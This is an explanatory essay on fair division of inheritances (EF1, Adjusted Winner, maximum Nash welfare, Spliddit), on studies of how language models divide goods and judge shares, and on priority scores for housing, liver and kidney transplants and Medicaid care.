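If the items must stay whole, an envy-free division may not exist. *Making the World Fairer* (Shah, 2017) gives the example of two people who want the same diamond. Researchers therefore use weaker standards. A division is envy-free up to one good, or EF1, if removing a single item from the envied person's share would eliminate any envy. Another standard uses each person's maximin share, which is the most they could be sure of getting if they sorted the items into as many piles as there are people and then received the worst pile. Greta does best by putting the house in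 one pile and everything else in the other, so her maximin share is 40 points, while Hugo's is 50.

Five of the eight ways to divide the items whole show how the standards differ:

| Greta gets | Hugo gets | Greta's points | Hugo's points | Envy-free | EF1 | Both get their maximin share | Efficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | Boat, paintings | 60 | 50 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| House, paintings | Boat | 90 | 30 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
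| Boat, paintings | House | 40 | 50 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paintings | House, boat | 30 | 80 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Everything | Nothing | 100 | 0 | No | No | No | Yes |

Efficiency alone is a weak requirement, since giving Greta everything satisfies it. EF1 can be weak too, because the one item it ignores may be the house. If the heirs take turns choosing and Greta goes first, she takes the house, Hugo takes the boat and she takes the paintings, which gives her 90 points and him 30. If Hugo goes first, he gets 80 and she gets 30. Taking turns always produces an EF1 division, but here the heirs' shares depend mostly on who wins the coin toss for first pick.

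The maximin share has a different weakness, which is that it allows unequal divisions that EF1 rules out. Suppose three people are dividing five items that they all value equally. However the items are split into three piles, the smallest has at most one item, so a division of three, one and one gives everyone their maximin share. EF1 requires two, two and one. An EF1 division also always exists, while Kurokawa, Procaccia and Wang have shown that it is sometimes impossible to give everyone their maximin share.

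### Adjusted Winner

Steven Brams and Alan Taylor designed a procedure called Adjusted Winner for two people who are willing to split one item if necessary. NYU's *Adjusted Winner* explains it with a divorcing couple. For Greta and Hugo, it works like this:

1. Each item goes to the person who gave it more points. Greta gets the house and the paintings, worth 90 points to her, and Hugo gets the boat, worth 30 to him.
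2. Greta is ahead, so the procedure divides her points by Hugo's for each item she holds. The ratio is 60/50 = 1.2 for the house and 30/20 = 1.5 for the paintings.
3. Greta gives up items, starting with the lowest ratio, until the two totals are equal. Giving up the whole house would leave her with 30 points and Hugo with 80, so they split it. If *p* is the fraction that goes to Hugo, then 90 − 60*p* = 30 + 50*p*, and *p* is 6/11.

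Hugo therefore gets the boat and about 55 per cent of the house, and Greta gets the paintings and the other 45 per cent. Each has about 57.3 points.

The ratios show how many points Greta loses for each point Hugo gains, which is 1.2 if she gives up the house and 1.5 if she gives up the paintings. If she gave up the paintings first, they would both end up with only 54.5 points.

If both people report their values truthfully, the result is envy-free, equitable and efficient. People have used the method in divorce settlements and to analyse political disputes (Aziz, Brânzei and colleagues, 2015, *The Adjusted Winner Procedure*). The method never needs to split more than one item, but the heirs cannot know in advance which one.

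Owning 55 per cent of a house is awkward. Greta and Hugo could share it by the month, or one could buy the other out. They could also sell it, an option that Bredereck, Briman and colleagues (2026), in *Adjusted Winner*, build into the procedure. Suppose a sale would raise money worth 50 points to either heir. Greta would keep the paintings, Hugo would keep the boat, and they would split the money equally, giving each a total of 55 points. That is about two points less than each would get by sharing the house, but they might accept the loss to avoid sharing a house with a sibling.

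Selling also takes time and can be painful, so Bredereck and colleagues let a mediator limit how much selling a plan can involve. They prove that an envy-free plan may still not exist, and that the most equal plan can leave someone envious. They also cite research on family property disputes, where people cared more about getting whole items, privacy and a workable result than about ideal fairness.

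The calculation also works only if the points for separate items can be added together. If the boat's only mooring is at the house, the boat may be worth much less to Hugo without the house, and this can't be worked out from the three separate numbers.

### Maximising the product of values

The main alternative is to choose the division with the highest product of everyone's points. Economists call this maximum Nash welfare, after the mathematician John Nash. If the items stay whole, Greta gets the house and Hugo gets everything else, because this gives the highest product, 60 × 50 = 3,000. Giving Greta the paintings as well would raise the total from 110 points to 120, but the product would fall to 2,700.

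If the heirs can split the house, three plausible rules give these results:

| Rule | Hugo's part of the house | Greta's points | Hugo's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 0% | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| Highest product | 45% | 63 | 52.5 | 115.5 |
| Adjusted Winner | 55% | 57.3 | 57.3 | 114.5 |

Under all three rules, Greta keeps the paintings and Hugo keeps the boat. Giving Hugo more of the house raises the product of their points as long as his points grow by a larger percentage than hers shrink. The result is a compromise between the other two rules. It is envy-free, but Greta gets more because she values the house more than he does.

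The product rule also works without a fixed budget of points. Suppose Hugo doubled all his numbers, to 100, 60 and 40. The rule that maximises the total would give him everything, because he would have the higher number for each item. The product rule would give the same division as before, because doubling his numbers doubles the product for every possible division.

*The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare* (Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues, 2019) proved that the product rule always gives an efficient EF1 division when items must stay whole and each person's value for a bundle is the sum of their values for the items in it. The division is efficient because making one person better off without making anyone else worse off would raise the product. *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods* (2022) sets out the longer argument for EF1.

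Suppose the product is as high as possible, but Hugo would still envy Greta after the removal of any one item from her share. Write *G* for the value of Greta's share to her, *H* for the value of Hugo's share to him, and *M* for the value of Greta's share to Hugo. Among the items in her share that Hugo wants, take the one with the lowest ratio of her value, *g*, to his value, *h*. Since it has the lowest ratio, *g*/*h* is at most *G*/*M*, so *gM* is at most *Gh*. Since Hugo would still be envious without this item, *H* + *h* is less than *M*. Giving him the item would change the product to

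(*G* − *g*)(*H* + *h*) = *GH* + *Gh* − *g*(*H* + *h*).

The last term is smaller than *Gh*, so the product would rise. But the product was already as high as possible, so this kind of envy cannot occur.

The product rule is the only rule of its type that offers this guarantee. The type includes every rule that applies a formula to the values people receive, such as their sum, and picks the division with the highest result. *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare* (2026) shows that the product rule remains the only one even if the guarantee is weakened to allow the removal of two items, ten, or any other fixed number. A rule that maximises the total can therefore leave someone envious of another person's share even after ten items are removed from it.

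When there are fewer items than people, someone gets nothing, so every possible division has a product of zero. *Fair Division of Indivisible Items* (2025) explains that the rule's full definition therefore gives something to as many people as possible, then maximises the product among them. Finding the best division is also hard in theory, because the number of possibilities grows quickly with the number of items, but Caragiannis and colleagues wrote a program that worked well on real cases.

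Both methods assume that the heirs are owed equal shares. If the will leaves Greta two thirds of the estate, an arbiter can count her points twice in the product and maximise *G* × *G* × *H*. Hugo then gets the boat and 10 per cent of the house. Greta has 84 points and Hugo 35, so each gets more than their share of the estate.

### Spliddit

Anyone can try the product rule on Spliddit, the free website that also divides credit among colleagues. Goldman and Procaccia (2020) describe its aims and methods in *Spliddit*. To divide goods, each person spreads 1,000 points over the items, which can include ones the site may split, such as money or land.

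The site used a different method before the product rule. According to Shah, a user trying to divide an inheritance found a simple case in which that method gave a result that looked plainly unfair. The method had been proven to meet a standard, but the standard itself allowed bad results. The researchers developed the product rule in response and put it on the site in May 2016.

Rent division on Spliddit suggests the same about freedom from envy. There are often many ways to split the rent so that no housemate would prefer another's room at its price, and the site once chose among them more or less arbitrarily. Procaccia and colleagues asked users to compare solutions to their own rent disputes. Users thought the envy-free split that gives the most to the housemate who gains least was significantly fairer than an arbitrary envy-free split.

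By 2017 the site had handled more than 35,000 problems, more than 25,000 of them about rent. The number of inheritances is less clear. *Don't Try This at Home*, by Cookson, Ebadian and Shah, uses records of 5,295 problems about goods. About 68 per cent involved three people and 63 per cent involved six items, so some users may have been trying out a sample problem rather than dividing an estate.

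The site stopped working in 2022, and Shah and Soroush Ebadian later restored it. Families who agree to use a tool like this should write down the rule as well as the website's name, so that someone else can do the calculation if the site disappears.

### Early models as planners

Greta and Hugo might skip all this and ask a language model to divide the estate fairly. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, tested how four models from 2024 handle such requests. They used ten small problems from an earlier questionnaire study by Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe, so they could compare the models' answers with people's. Each model answered each problem 100 times. This table gives the percentage of answers that met each standard, and one answer could meet several:

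| | Efficient | Envy-free | As equal as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 45.8 | 43.8 | 30.7 |
| GPT-4o | 68.7 | 40.9 | 8.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.1 | 51.1 | 7.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 71.0 | 25.8 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 39.7 | 38.6 | 7.9 |

The models differed from people most clearly on equality. In one problem, 32.6 per cent of people chose a perfectly equal division. GPT-4o chose it once in 100 attempts, and the other three models never did. Three of the four models also gave efficient answers more often than people did.

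The evidence that models select for envy-free divisions is weaker. When no division was both envy-free and as equal as possible, they often gave an envy-free one and hardly ever the most equal one. But most of the problems had several envy-free divisions and only one perfectly equal division. One problem had 28 envy-free divisions, so a model could easily have given one of them without selecting for envy-freeness.

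Another problem shows how the standards can conflict. Three people divide three items and five units of money, and they value the items as follows:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Person 2 | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Person 3 | 50 | 5 | 45 |

Suppose each person gets the item with their own number. If the money goes to person 2, everyone's share is worth 45 to them, but person 3 envies person 1, whose item is worth 50 to person 3. If the money goes to person 3 instead, nobody envies anyone, but the shares are worth 45, 40 and 50 to the people who get them. About 55 per cent of people chose the equal division and 13 per cent chose the envy-free one. GPT-4o gave the equal division in 8 per cent of its answers and Gemini in 2 per cent, while Claude and Llama never gave either division.

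This was probably in part because the models failed to find the answer. When Hosseini and Khanna gave them a short menu of divisions and asked which was fairest, GPT-4o chose the perfectly equal one more than 60 per cent of the time in each of five problems, and Claude did so more than 70 per cent of the time in four of them. Gemini and Llama still almost never did. When the models had to produce their own division, their explanations showed that they often handed out items one at a time to whoever wanted them most, and made errors in comparing values. A model's proposal is therefore an unreliable guide to what it would call fair if it saw all the options.

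Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026), in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a much larger scale. They generated tens of thousands of problems with two to ten people, typically five people and 15 items, and asked for a "fair" division without defining the word. The values each person gave the items could add up to different totals, such as 130 points for Hugo and 100 for Greta.

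They scored each division in two ways. The first score is its total value as a percentage of the highest possible total. The second measures how close it comes to EF1. A score of 35 per cent means that, in the worst comparison, someone values their own share at only 35 per cent of another person's share, even after the removal of the best item from the other share. The average scores were:

| | Total value | Closeness to EF1 |
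|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 36% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 94% | 17% |
| Product rule | 86% | 100% |

The models achieved slightly more total value than the product rule but gave people far more reason to envy each other's shares. The envy problem worsened as the differences between people's total values grew, because the models kept giving items to the people with the highest numbers. For Greta and Hugo, the equivalent would be to treat a split that gives Greta 90 points and Hugo 30 as fair.

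Describing the people as siblings dividing heirlooms after a parent's death made little difference. The models did better on real Spliddit problems, in which everyone has the same total of 1,000 points. The models were also instructed to return only the division, without any written reasoning, which may have encouraged them to simply give each item to the highest bidder.

Cookson and colleagues then tried to steer the models towards EF1. Defining EF1 and asking for it helped somewhat, but the scores still fell as people's totals diverged. Presenting the task as a pure mathematics problem, with no mention of fairness or of dividing goods, worked better for GPT-4o and Gemini, whose scores then stayed stable. The word "fair" seems to have introduced ideas that conflicted with the instruction. Claude still favoured total value with the mathematical version.

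### Models in a claimant's place

In *Fair Like Us?* (September 2026), Han, Hosseini and colleagues asked models to judge divisions from the position of someone receiving a share. They built on an earlier experiment in which 150 people, mostly in the United States and Canada, each judged ten divisions of pirate treasure. Every problem had four pirates and ten items, and each pirate valued each item at between $1 and $50. Some people said whether their share was acceptable, and others said whether they would keep it or swap with another pirate. Each model took the place of each of the 150 people in turn, judging the same problems in the same order.

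OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra gave the same judgement as the person it replaced 60.88 per cent of the time. The other models in the main comparison ranged from 55 to 67 per cent, and the highest score belonged to Phi-4, a small model. This table shows how often people and GPT-5.6 Terra accepted their share, depending on the best standard that the division met:

| Standard met | People | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
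| Envy-free | 81% | 100% |
| Proportional: at least a quarter of the value | 66% | 47% |
| Maximin share, but less than a quarter | 46% | 0.7% |
| One more item would bring the share up to a quarter | 48% | 0.7% |
| EF1, but with some envy | 39% | 4% |

People and GPT-5.6 Terra ranked the standards in the same order, but people accepted the weaker ones a little under half of the time, while the model almost never did.

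People disagree with one another, so some disagreement is to be expected behind an agreement rate of 61 per cent, even on a yes-or-no question. DeepSeek-70B accepted each type of division about as often as people did, but matched individual people only 63 per cent of the time. The table is better evidence than the overall rate that GPT-5.6 Terra differs from people, because it shows a consistent difference in one direction.

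The wording of the question explains part of the difference. People judged 73 per cent of divisions fair when asked whether their share was acceptable, but only 31 per cent when asked whether they wanted to swap. Apparently, many people will accept a share that they would still trade for a better one. The wording made little difference for GPT-5.6 Terra, which judged 30 per cent of divisions fair on the first question and 26 per cent on the second.

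People were also more generous than GPT-5.6 Terra. They made 17 per cent of the swaps that would help another pirate but leave themselves worse off, while the model made none. The model made 85 per cent of the swaps that would help both sides, compared with 47.5 per cent for people. Telling models that they were generous, or that the pirates were siblings or refugees, did not consistently make them more or less strict.

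Han and colleagues warn that making the standard stricter does not make it safer. When the three people value the five items equally, the most even division gives two of them two items each and the third only one. A model that accepts only envy-free shares would accept this division for either of the first two people but reject it for the third. If each person sent such a model to negotiate, the models would never agree, because any division of the five items leaves someone with fewer than someone else.

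### Planner or recipient

The last two studies seem to contradict each other. The models in one gave up freedom from envy to raise the total value, while the models in the other rarely accepted a division that wasn't envy-free. The most likely explanation is that the models played different roles. A planner who sees everyone's valuations can look for the division with the highest total. A recipient has only its own valuations to consider and can easily see whether another share looks better. The models may simply have been maximising the total as planners and the value of their own share as recipients.

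Hosseini and Khanna gave models the same problem in two roles, as an outside planner and as a person receiving a share. The models' answers changed with the role, while people's answers did not change significantly. The change was not always selfish, since in further tests models sometimes sacrificed their own share.

The studies differ in other ways, however. The planners were models from 2024, and GPT-5.6 Terra is much newer. The planners also had to construct a division, while the recipients only had to judge one, and the menu experiment showed that this difference alone can reverse a model's choice. A better test would have one current model divide the estate as a planner, then judge the result as Greta and as Hugo. Anyone who plans to use a model as an arbiter could run this test in an afternoon.

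### Who should choose the standard

There is a reasonable case for letting the model choose. Most families have never heard of EF1, and once Greta and Hugo see the figures, she has a reason to argue for the highest total and he for equality. Cookson and colleagues suggest that a model with enough background might favour fairness for siblings with a history of rivalry and efficiency for those who get on well. A good human mediator might do something similar.

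But Hugo should have a say in whether getting on well with his sister is a reason for him to receive less. The experiments also cast doubt on whether a model would choose for reasons like these. Its standard can depend on its role, on whether it is given a menu and on how someone words the question. Han and colleagues examined the written reasoning of three models and found that the standard usually depended more on what the model was asked to decide than on the division itself. The person who writes the prompt may therefore choose the standard for thousands of families without realising it.

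As with debts, it is better to choose the standard early, before the heirs enter any points. A model can explain the options with invented examples and help the heirs describe what they want. It might ask Hugo whether he would still want the boat without the mooring, or point out that Greta has given 30 points to paintings she has never seen. Cookson and colleagues propose a similar arrangement, in which a model helps define the problem and a conventional algorithm divides the goods. A current model could write and run that algorithm itself, and the heirs or their lawyers could check the result by repeating the calculation.

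Han and colleagues advise designers to have a model report the standard it used. This would help, but the parties should also see the standard before the division. If they cannot agree on one, a mediator, a court or the operator of the service should set a default and tell them what it is. The product rule is a sensible default when items must stay whole. Adjusted Winner suits two people who care more about equality and are willing to share or sell one item.

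## Rationing housing, transplants and care by score

A housing office with one flat and forty applicants can house one household and must leave the others waiting. It can't have the applicants share the flat, sell it, or let one buy the others out, as Greta and Hugo could with their mother's house. Asking applicants how much they want the flat wouldn't help, since all forty would say they want it very much. Many institutions therefore use a priority score, a number they calculate from facts about each applicant.

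### How a priority score works

The designers of a score choose the factors that should count, such as urgency and time spent waiting, and decide how to measure them. They then give each factor a weight. Staff multiply each applicant's measurements by the weights, add up the results, rank everyone by their total and go down the list until there is nothing left to give. With measurements *f* and weights *w*, the score is

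*S* = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*f*ₙ.

Suppose two applicants, X and Y, want the last flat, and the office measures both factors on a scale from 0 to 10:

| | Urgency | Waiting time | Score with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 1 | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| Y | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

X gets the flat if urgency has more than 62.5 per cent of the weight, and Y gets it if urgency has less. The office cannot work out which weight is right by learning more about X and Y, because that is a choice of principle, like the partners' choice between capital and hours.

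The choice of scale can also change who gets the flat. If the office measured waiting time from 0 to 20 but kept the weights at 0.7 and 0.3, X would have 6.9 points and Y 7.8, so Y would get it. Small scoring errors can decide a case too. With the original scales and weights, if an assessor gave X an 8 for urgency instead of a 9, X would fall to 5.9, just below Y.

### The VI-SPDAT and homelessness

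Since 2012, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development has required communities that take its homelessness funding to assess people in a standard way and give priority to the most vulnerable, according to the USC Center for AI in Society's *CESTTRR Final Report 2023*. Many chose the Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT). More than a thousand North American communities have used it, according to *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025).

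The VI-SPDAT is a short questionnaire that assigns points for a person's answers about their housing history, health and social support. Workers need very little training to give it. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025) explains that scores in Los Angeles ran from 0 to 17, and that a score of 8 or more put someone in line for permanent supportive housing, which combines an affordable home with help from a case manager. People with the highest scores had priority.

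The VI-SPDAT questionnaire seems to have disadvantaged people of colour. In 2019 the consultancy C4 Innovations examined the assessments with four communities, after providers had reported that the assessments put White people ahead of Black and Indigenous people (*CES Racial Equity Analysis 2019*, 2019). Hennepin County in Minnesota stopped using the questionnaire in March 2020. Its notice, *VI-SPDAT will no longer be used* (2020), cited C4's conclusion that the tool unfairly favoured White people, and added a concern that the questions were needlessly traumatic. By 2022 at least three studies had found racial disparities, according to the National Alliance to End Homelessness (2022).

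One likely reason is that the questionnaire relies on what people tell a stranger. Someone who does not trust the interviewer enough to mention an illness gets no points for it. The Alliance also notes evidence that people's answers vary depending on who interviews them.

The evidence on whether the scores predict anything is mixed. The Alliance describes one study in which the youth version predicted who would become homeless again and another, of single adults, that found the opposite. These studies are hard to interpret because if high scorers get housing first and it keeps them from becoming homeless again, a score that identified the right people could look like a poor predictor.

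The scores may also have affected housing decisions less than people assumed. Pokharel and colleagues had records from St. Louis for 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people, about a fifth of whom received intensive housing help. If we pick at random one single adult who got this help and one who did not, the one who got it had the higher score about 69 per cent of the time. The figure was 53 per cent for families and 51 per cent for young people, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. Caseworkers apparently used their own judgement or were limited to the places available.

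OrgCode, the consultancy behind the questionnaire, announced in December 2020 that communities should phase it out. OrgCode no longer updates or supports the questionnaire, and no single replacement has taken over. The Canadian Alliance to End Homelessness tells communities that they can keep their existing tools and should weigh the risks of switching without a viable alternative. It thinks all such tools probably contain some systemic bias, but communities still need a common set of questions.

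### Livers in the United Kingdom

According to *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (2024), British transplant centres received livers from donors in their own area until 2018 and mostly gave them to the patients who seemed to need them most. The National Liver Offering Scheme then began offering livers to named patients anywhere in the country. It covers livers from donors who died of a brain injury, about half of the total. Doctors at the nearest centre still choose who gets a liver from a donor whose heart stopped.

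The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, explains that the health service considered three aims. It could put the sickest patients first (need), choose those who would live longest after a transplant (utility), or choose those whose lives a transplant would extend the most (benefit). These invented patients show how the aims conflict:

| | Expected years alive in the next five, without a transplant | With a transplant | Gain |
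|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 0.5 | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| Patient B | 0.8 | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| Patient C | 3.0 | 4.8 | 1.8 |

A gets the liver under need, C under utility and B under benefit. The health service chose benefit. For most patients, a computer calculates a Transplant Benefit Score whenever a liver becomes available, and the person with the highest score for that liver gets the offer. The formula uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, according to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*

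Younger patients scored badly. The figures below are medians from a model based on patients whom the Edinburgh transplant unit assessed between 2002 and 2023. The two age groups were equally ill by the standard measures of liver disease.

| | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
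| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Almost all of the difference comes from the first row. The formula predicts that older patients will die much sooner without a transplant, but it gives younger patients no advantage after one. This is because it counts only the first five years (1,826 days) after a transplant, and both groups are already predicted to survive for nearly that long. A 30-year-old might live another 40 years with a new liver, but the formula counts at most five of them.

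The scheme has a reasonable defence. After it began, short-term deaths on the waiting list fell, and death rates became more equal across age groups. Scoring patients over a longer period would favour the young, but nobody could check the predictions for decades. The age gap is harder to defend if the current predictions are wrong, which they may be, because the follow-up was limited and the waiting-list data may be biased. In the Edinburgh model, some older patients could score high enough to expect an offer before their disease met the usual minimum severity for a transplant, while many younger patients had to become severely ill first. The American and Eurotransplant schemes did not give priority by age.

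Critics have included people with primary sclerosing cholangitis (PSC), a liver disease that doctors typically diagnose in patients' twenties or thirties. PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025) complained that the weight of each variable was unclear and asked for peer review of the formula. An official review in 2025 then recommended large changes. According to PSC Support, responding to a draft, the review proposed a score based on need, with no unadjusted use of age, a calculator for people to work out their scores, and an appeals process. In December 2025, *Medical Director Bulletin* (Manas, 2025) announced that the review was complete and that implementation would come next. This could take a while, since PSC Support points out that some earlier changes to the scheme had still not happened more than five years after the authorities agreed to them.

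### Care hours in Arkansas and budgets in Idaho

A formula can also determine how much help each person gets. In Arkansas, nurses used to decide the hours of home care for disabled people on Medicaid, the public health programme for people with low incomes. In 2016 the state merged two programmes into ARChoices and began setting the hours by formula. The formula sorted people into groups by their diagnoses and assessment answers, and their hours depended largely on their group.

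Most people could then get fewer than 40 hours a week, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). The old limits were 48 hours in one programme and 56 in the other. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer at Legal Aid of Arkansas, told the newspaper that most recipients went from about eight hours of care a day to about five.

Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices* reports that around 100 people sought the organisation's help in a year. Most had been receiving at least 40 hours of care a week and had lost between 20 and 60 per cent of those hours. Someone on 40 hours who lost 60 per cent would have 16 left, little more than two hours a day for washing, dressing, eating and getting to the toilet. These 100 people were not a fair sample, because people whose hours had increased had no reason to seek legal help. But the state had not published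 figures on who gained and who lost, so outsiders had little other evidence. The formula was 16 pages long, and senior officials testified that they did not understand it.

The Arkansas Department of Human Services says federal officials approved the new programme on the understanding that it would use an objective tool to allocate hours of care. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, one of those officials later wrote that Arkansas could not let nurses set the hours at their discretion.

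In May 2018 county judge Wendell Griffen ordered the department to stop using the formula, and he had to repeat the order a week later. About 8,800 people were in the programme at the time, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018). Griffen ruled that the state had not given the public adequate notice before adopting the formula. He did not decide whether the hours were fair, so the ruling is not evidence that the formula measured need badly.

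Arkansas moved to a different system in 2019. According to the advocates' account in *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, the new system classed 30 per cent of the people in the programme as ineligible for any care, and many lost their care before they could appeal. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023) reports that the state agreed in 2023 to pay $460,000 to settle a lawsuit over these cuts and to change its procedures. Revisions in the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Personal Care and Arkansas Independent Assessment Provider Manuals* now explain how assessments place ARChoices applicants in tiers.

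The dispute in Idaho has lasted even longer. The state used a budget tool to set how much Medicaid would spend on support for each adult with a developmental disability. People whose budgets fell sued in January 2012, in K.W. v. Armstrong. In 2016 a federal court held that the state "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights", according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans*. The court objected to how Idaho set people's budgets, whereas the Arkansas ruling concerned only how the state had introduced its formula.

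The state agreed to build a new, constitutionally adequate tool, and the court approved the settlement in January 2017. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2025) shows that the judge was still supervising the case eight years later. One delay arose because the publisher of an assessment that Idaho was considering would not let Medicaid recipients see the manual. The ACLU of Idaho reports that a magistrate judge ruled that Idaho could not keep the manual from people challenging their budgets. The court appointed a special master in 2024 to help create the new system. The ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the state was still holding public sessions on how to choose an assessment. The Idaho Council on Developmental Disabilities reported a shortlist of three assessments.

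### Correcting a score when other people are waiting

Arkansas can give someone back ten hours of care without taking them from anyone else, although the state has to find the money. But correcting someone's place in a queue by moving them up moves others down.

In the United States, patients could start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant once their estimated kidney function fell to 20 or below. Doctors estimate kidney function from a blood test, and for years the usual formulas raised the estimate for Black patients. The same test result could give an estimate of 19 for a White patient and 22 for a Black patient of the same age and sex. The White patient could then start building up waiting time immediately, while the Black patient had to get sicker first.

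SRTR (2024), the US registry of transplant recipients, describes the correction. In July 2022 the national transplant network, OPTN, banned formulas that include race. The ban helped new patients but did not change the existing queue, so from January 2023 hospitals also had to check their records. If a Black patient's kidney function estimate on an earlier test would have been 20 or below without the race adjustment, the hospital could backdate that patient's waiting time to the day of that test.

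More than 21,000 people were credited with more waiting time, according to the American Kidney Fund. In early data from UNOS, which ran the transplant network for the government, the median gain was 1.7 years, and 506 of these patients received a kidney in the first six months.

To see the effect on everyone else, suppose four patients have waited 5.0, 4.2, 3.9 and 3.0 years and are otherwise identical. If the last patient gets 1.7 years back, their total rises to 4.7 years and they move up to second place. When three kidneys arrive, the patient with 3.9 years, who would have received the third, has to keep waiting.

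Khazanchi and colleagues published a study of the national results in JAMA Internal Medicine. HealthDay (2026) reports that the policy was associated with more transplants for Black patients, and the American Kidney Fund puts the increase at about five per 1,000 listings. Particle.news' *OPTN Lookback to Fix Race-Based Kidney Test Boosted Black Transplants* adds that the rate for other patients did not change significantly. Some of those other patients must still have lost places. If the number of kidneys stayed the same and Black patients held a third of the listings, five more transplants per 1,000 listings for them would mean about 2.5 fewer per 1,000 for everyone else. Ordinary variation could easily hide a loss of that size.

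The patients who moved down had done nothing wrong, but a faulty formula had given them the places they lost. Leaving the queue unchanged would have protected them by keeping Black patients at a disadvantage because of the error.

Many patients who were owed waiting time did not get it. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 eligible patients at one hospital. Of these, 109 got time back, but another 104 lacked the laboratory records to prove their case, and nine had died. An institution that uses a score should therefore keep the original measurements in case it has to recalculate the score.

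Changing a rule also moves some people down the list, even when nobody has made a mistake. On 2 December 2026, NHS Blood and Transplant announced that children in the UK would get much higher priority for suitable adult hearts from the following week. Children had been behind adults in the queue for hearts from donors aged 16 or over, and doctors and families had complained that children waited five times as long, according to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026). Some adults will now wait longer because the health service has decided to give childhood more weight.

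### Scores and human judgement

The usual argument for scores is consistency. If X and Y apply at two offices that use the same score, the same person should rank first at both, whether or not either applicant knows the caseworker. A published score also shows how much each factor counts. Y can see that urgency counts for 70 per cent and argue that it should count for less, which is much harder when an official weighs the factors without stating the weights.

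The kidney case shows that a formula's errors can be corrected for many patients at once. After doctors accepted that the race adjustment was wrong, hospitals could recalculate thousands of waiting times. They could not have done this if each doctor had decided by personal impression when a patient's waiting time began. But the formula had also spread the error to every hospital that used it, harming more people than a single biased doctor would have.

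Critics reply that scores often measure the wrong thing. The VI-SPDAT measured what people were willing to disclose, and the kidney formula treated race as a sign of health. A technical detail in a score can also hide a choice of principle. Few people who read that British livers go to those who benefit most would guess that the score counts only the first five years of benefit. And publishing a formula does not open it to argument if it has 28 inputs or runs to 16 pages. A simpler score might predict less accurately, but more people could check it and object to it.

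People can also notice things a score leaves out. Pokharel and colleagues cite their earlier research on caseworkers in homeless services, who sometimes gave intensive help to less vulnerable households that would gain more from it. Whether this was wise discretion or a departure from the rules depends on whether housing should go to the people who need it most or the people it would help most. The caseworkers in effect chose benefit over need, as the liver scheme did, but without any public decision.

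A common compromise is to show an official the score and let them decide, but seeing a score can change what people value. Pokharel and colleagues describe an experiment by Kube and others in which 458 people chose between pairs of homeless households. Seeing predictions of who would become homeless again made undecided participants more likely to choose households with better prospects, and made those with a clear preference more consistent in it. An institution may therefore change who gets help even if it introduces a score only as advice.

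This evidence suggests comparing a score with caseworkers' judgment, though it doesn't settle whether an institution should use one. The VI-SPDAT's racial disparities count against it only if caseworkers would do better without it, and Hennepin County had to find that out by trying something else. Applicants may also learn to tailor their answers to get a better score, which a caseworker who knows them might notice.

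### Language models as scorers

A language model could read applicants' whole files, including details that no questionnaire asks about, and estimate who needs help most. The tests from 2025 and 2026 give reasons for caution, though mostly about small or old models.

Pokharel and colleagues asked two small models, which they could run on their own computers to protect people's privacy, to rank the households in the St. Louis records. The models compared two households at a time, and an algorithm combined the answers into a ranking. When the researchers repeated the process, the correlation between the same model's two rankings ranged from 0.03 to 0.48, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. Some of this instability may have come from the method, since each run used a different random 40 per cent of the possible pairs, but a household's place should not depend on which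 run the office used. The rankings also had almost nothing in common with the VI-SPDAT's, though that alone would not prove the models wrong, given the VI-SPDAT's record.

They also gave larger models, including GPT-4, ten invented pairs of households. When given only predictions of who would become homeless again, each model was highly consistent, but GPT-3.5 Turbo nearly always chose the household at greater risk, while the others tended to choose the one with better prospects. An office that switched models could therefore go from prioritising need to prioritising outcomes without anyone deciding to.

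A later study by the same team, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, separates two kinds of consistency. A model contradicts itself if it puts household A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A. If *T* is the number of these circular trios and *T*ₘₐₓ is the largest number possible, the coefficient of consistency is

ζ = 1 − *T*/*T*ₘₐₓ.

Five households can form at most five circular trios, so a single one gives a ζ of 0.8. The other kind of consistency is getting the same ranking on a second run. A model that put the households in a random order and then answered every question according to that order would have a perfect ζ but produce a new ranking each time.

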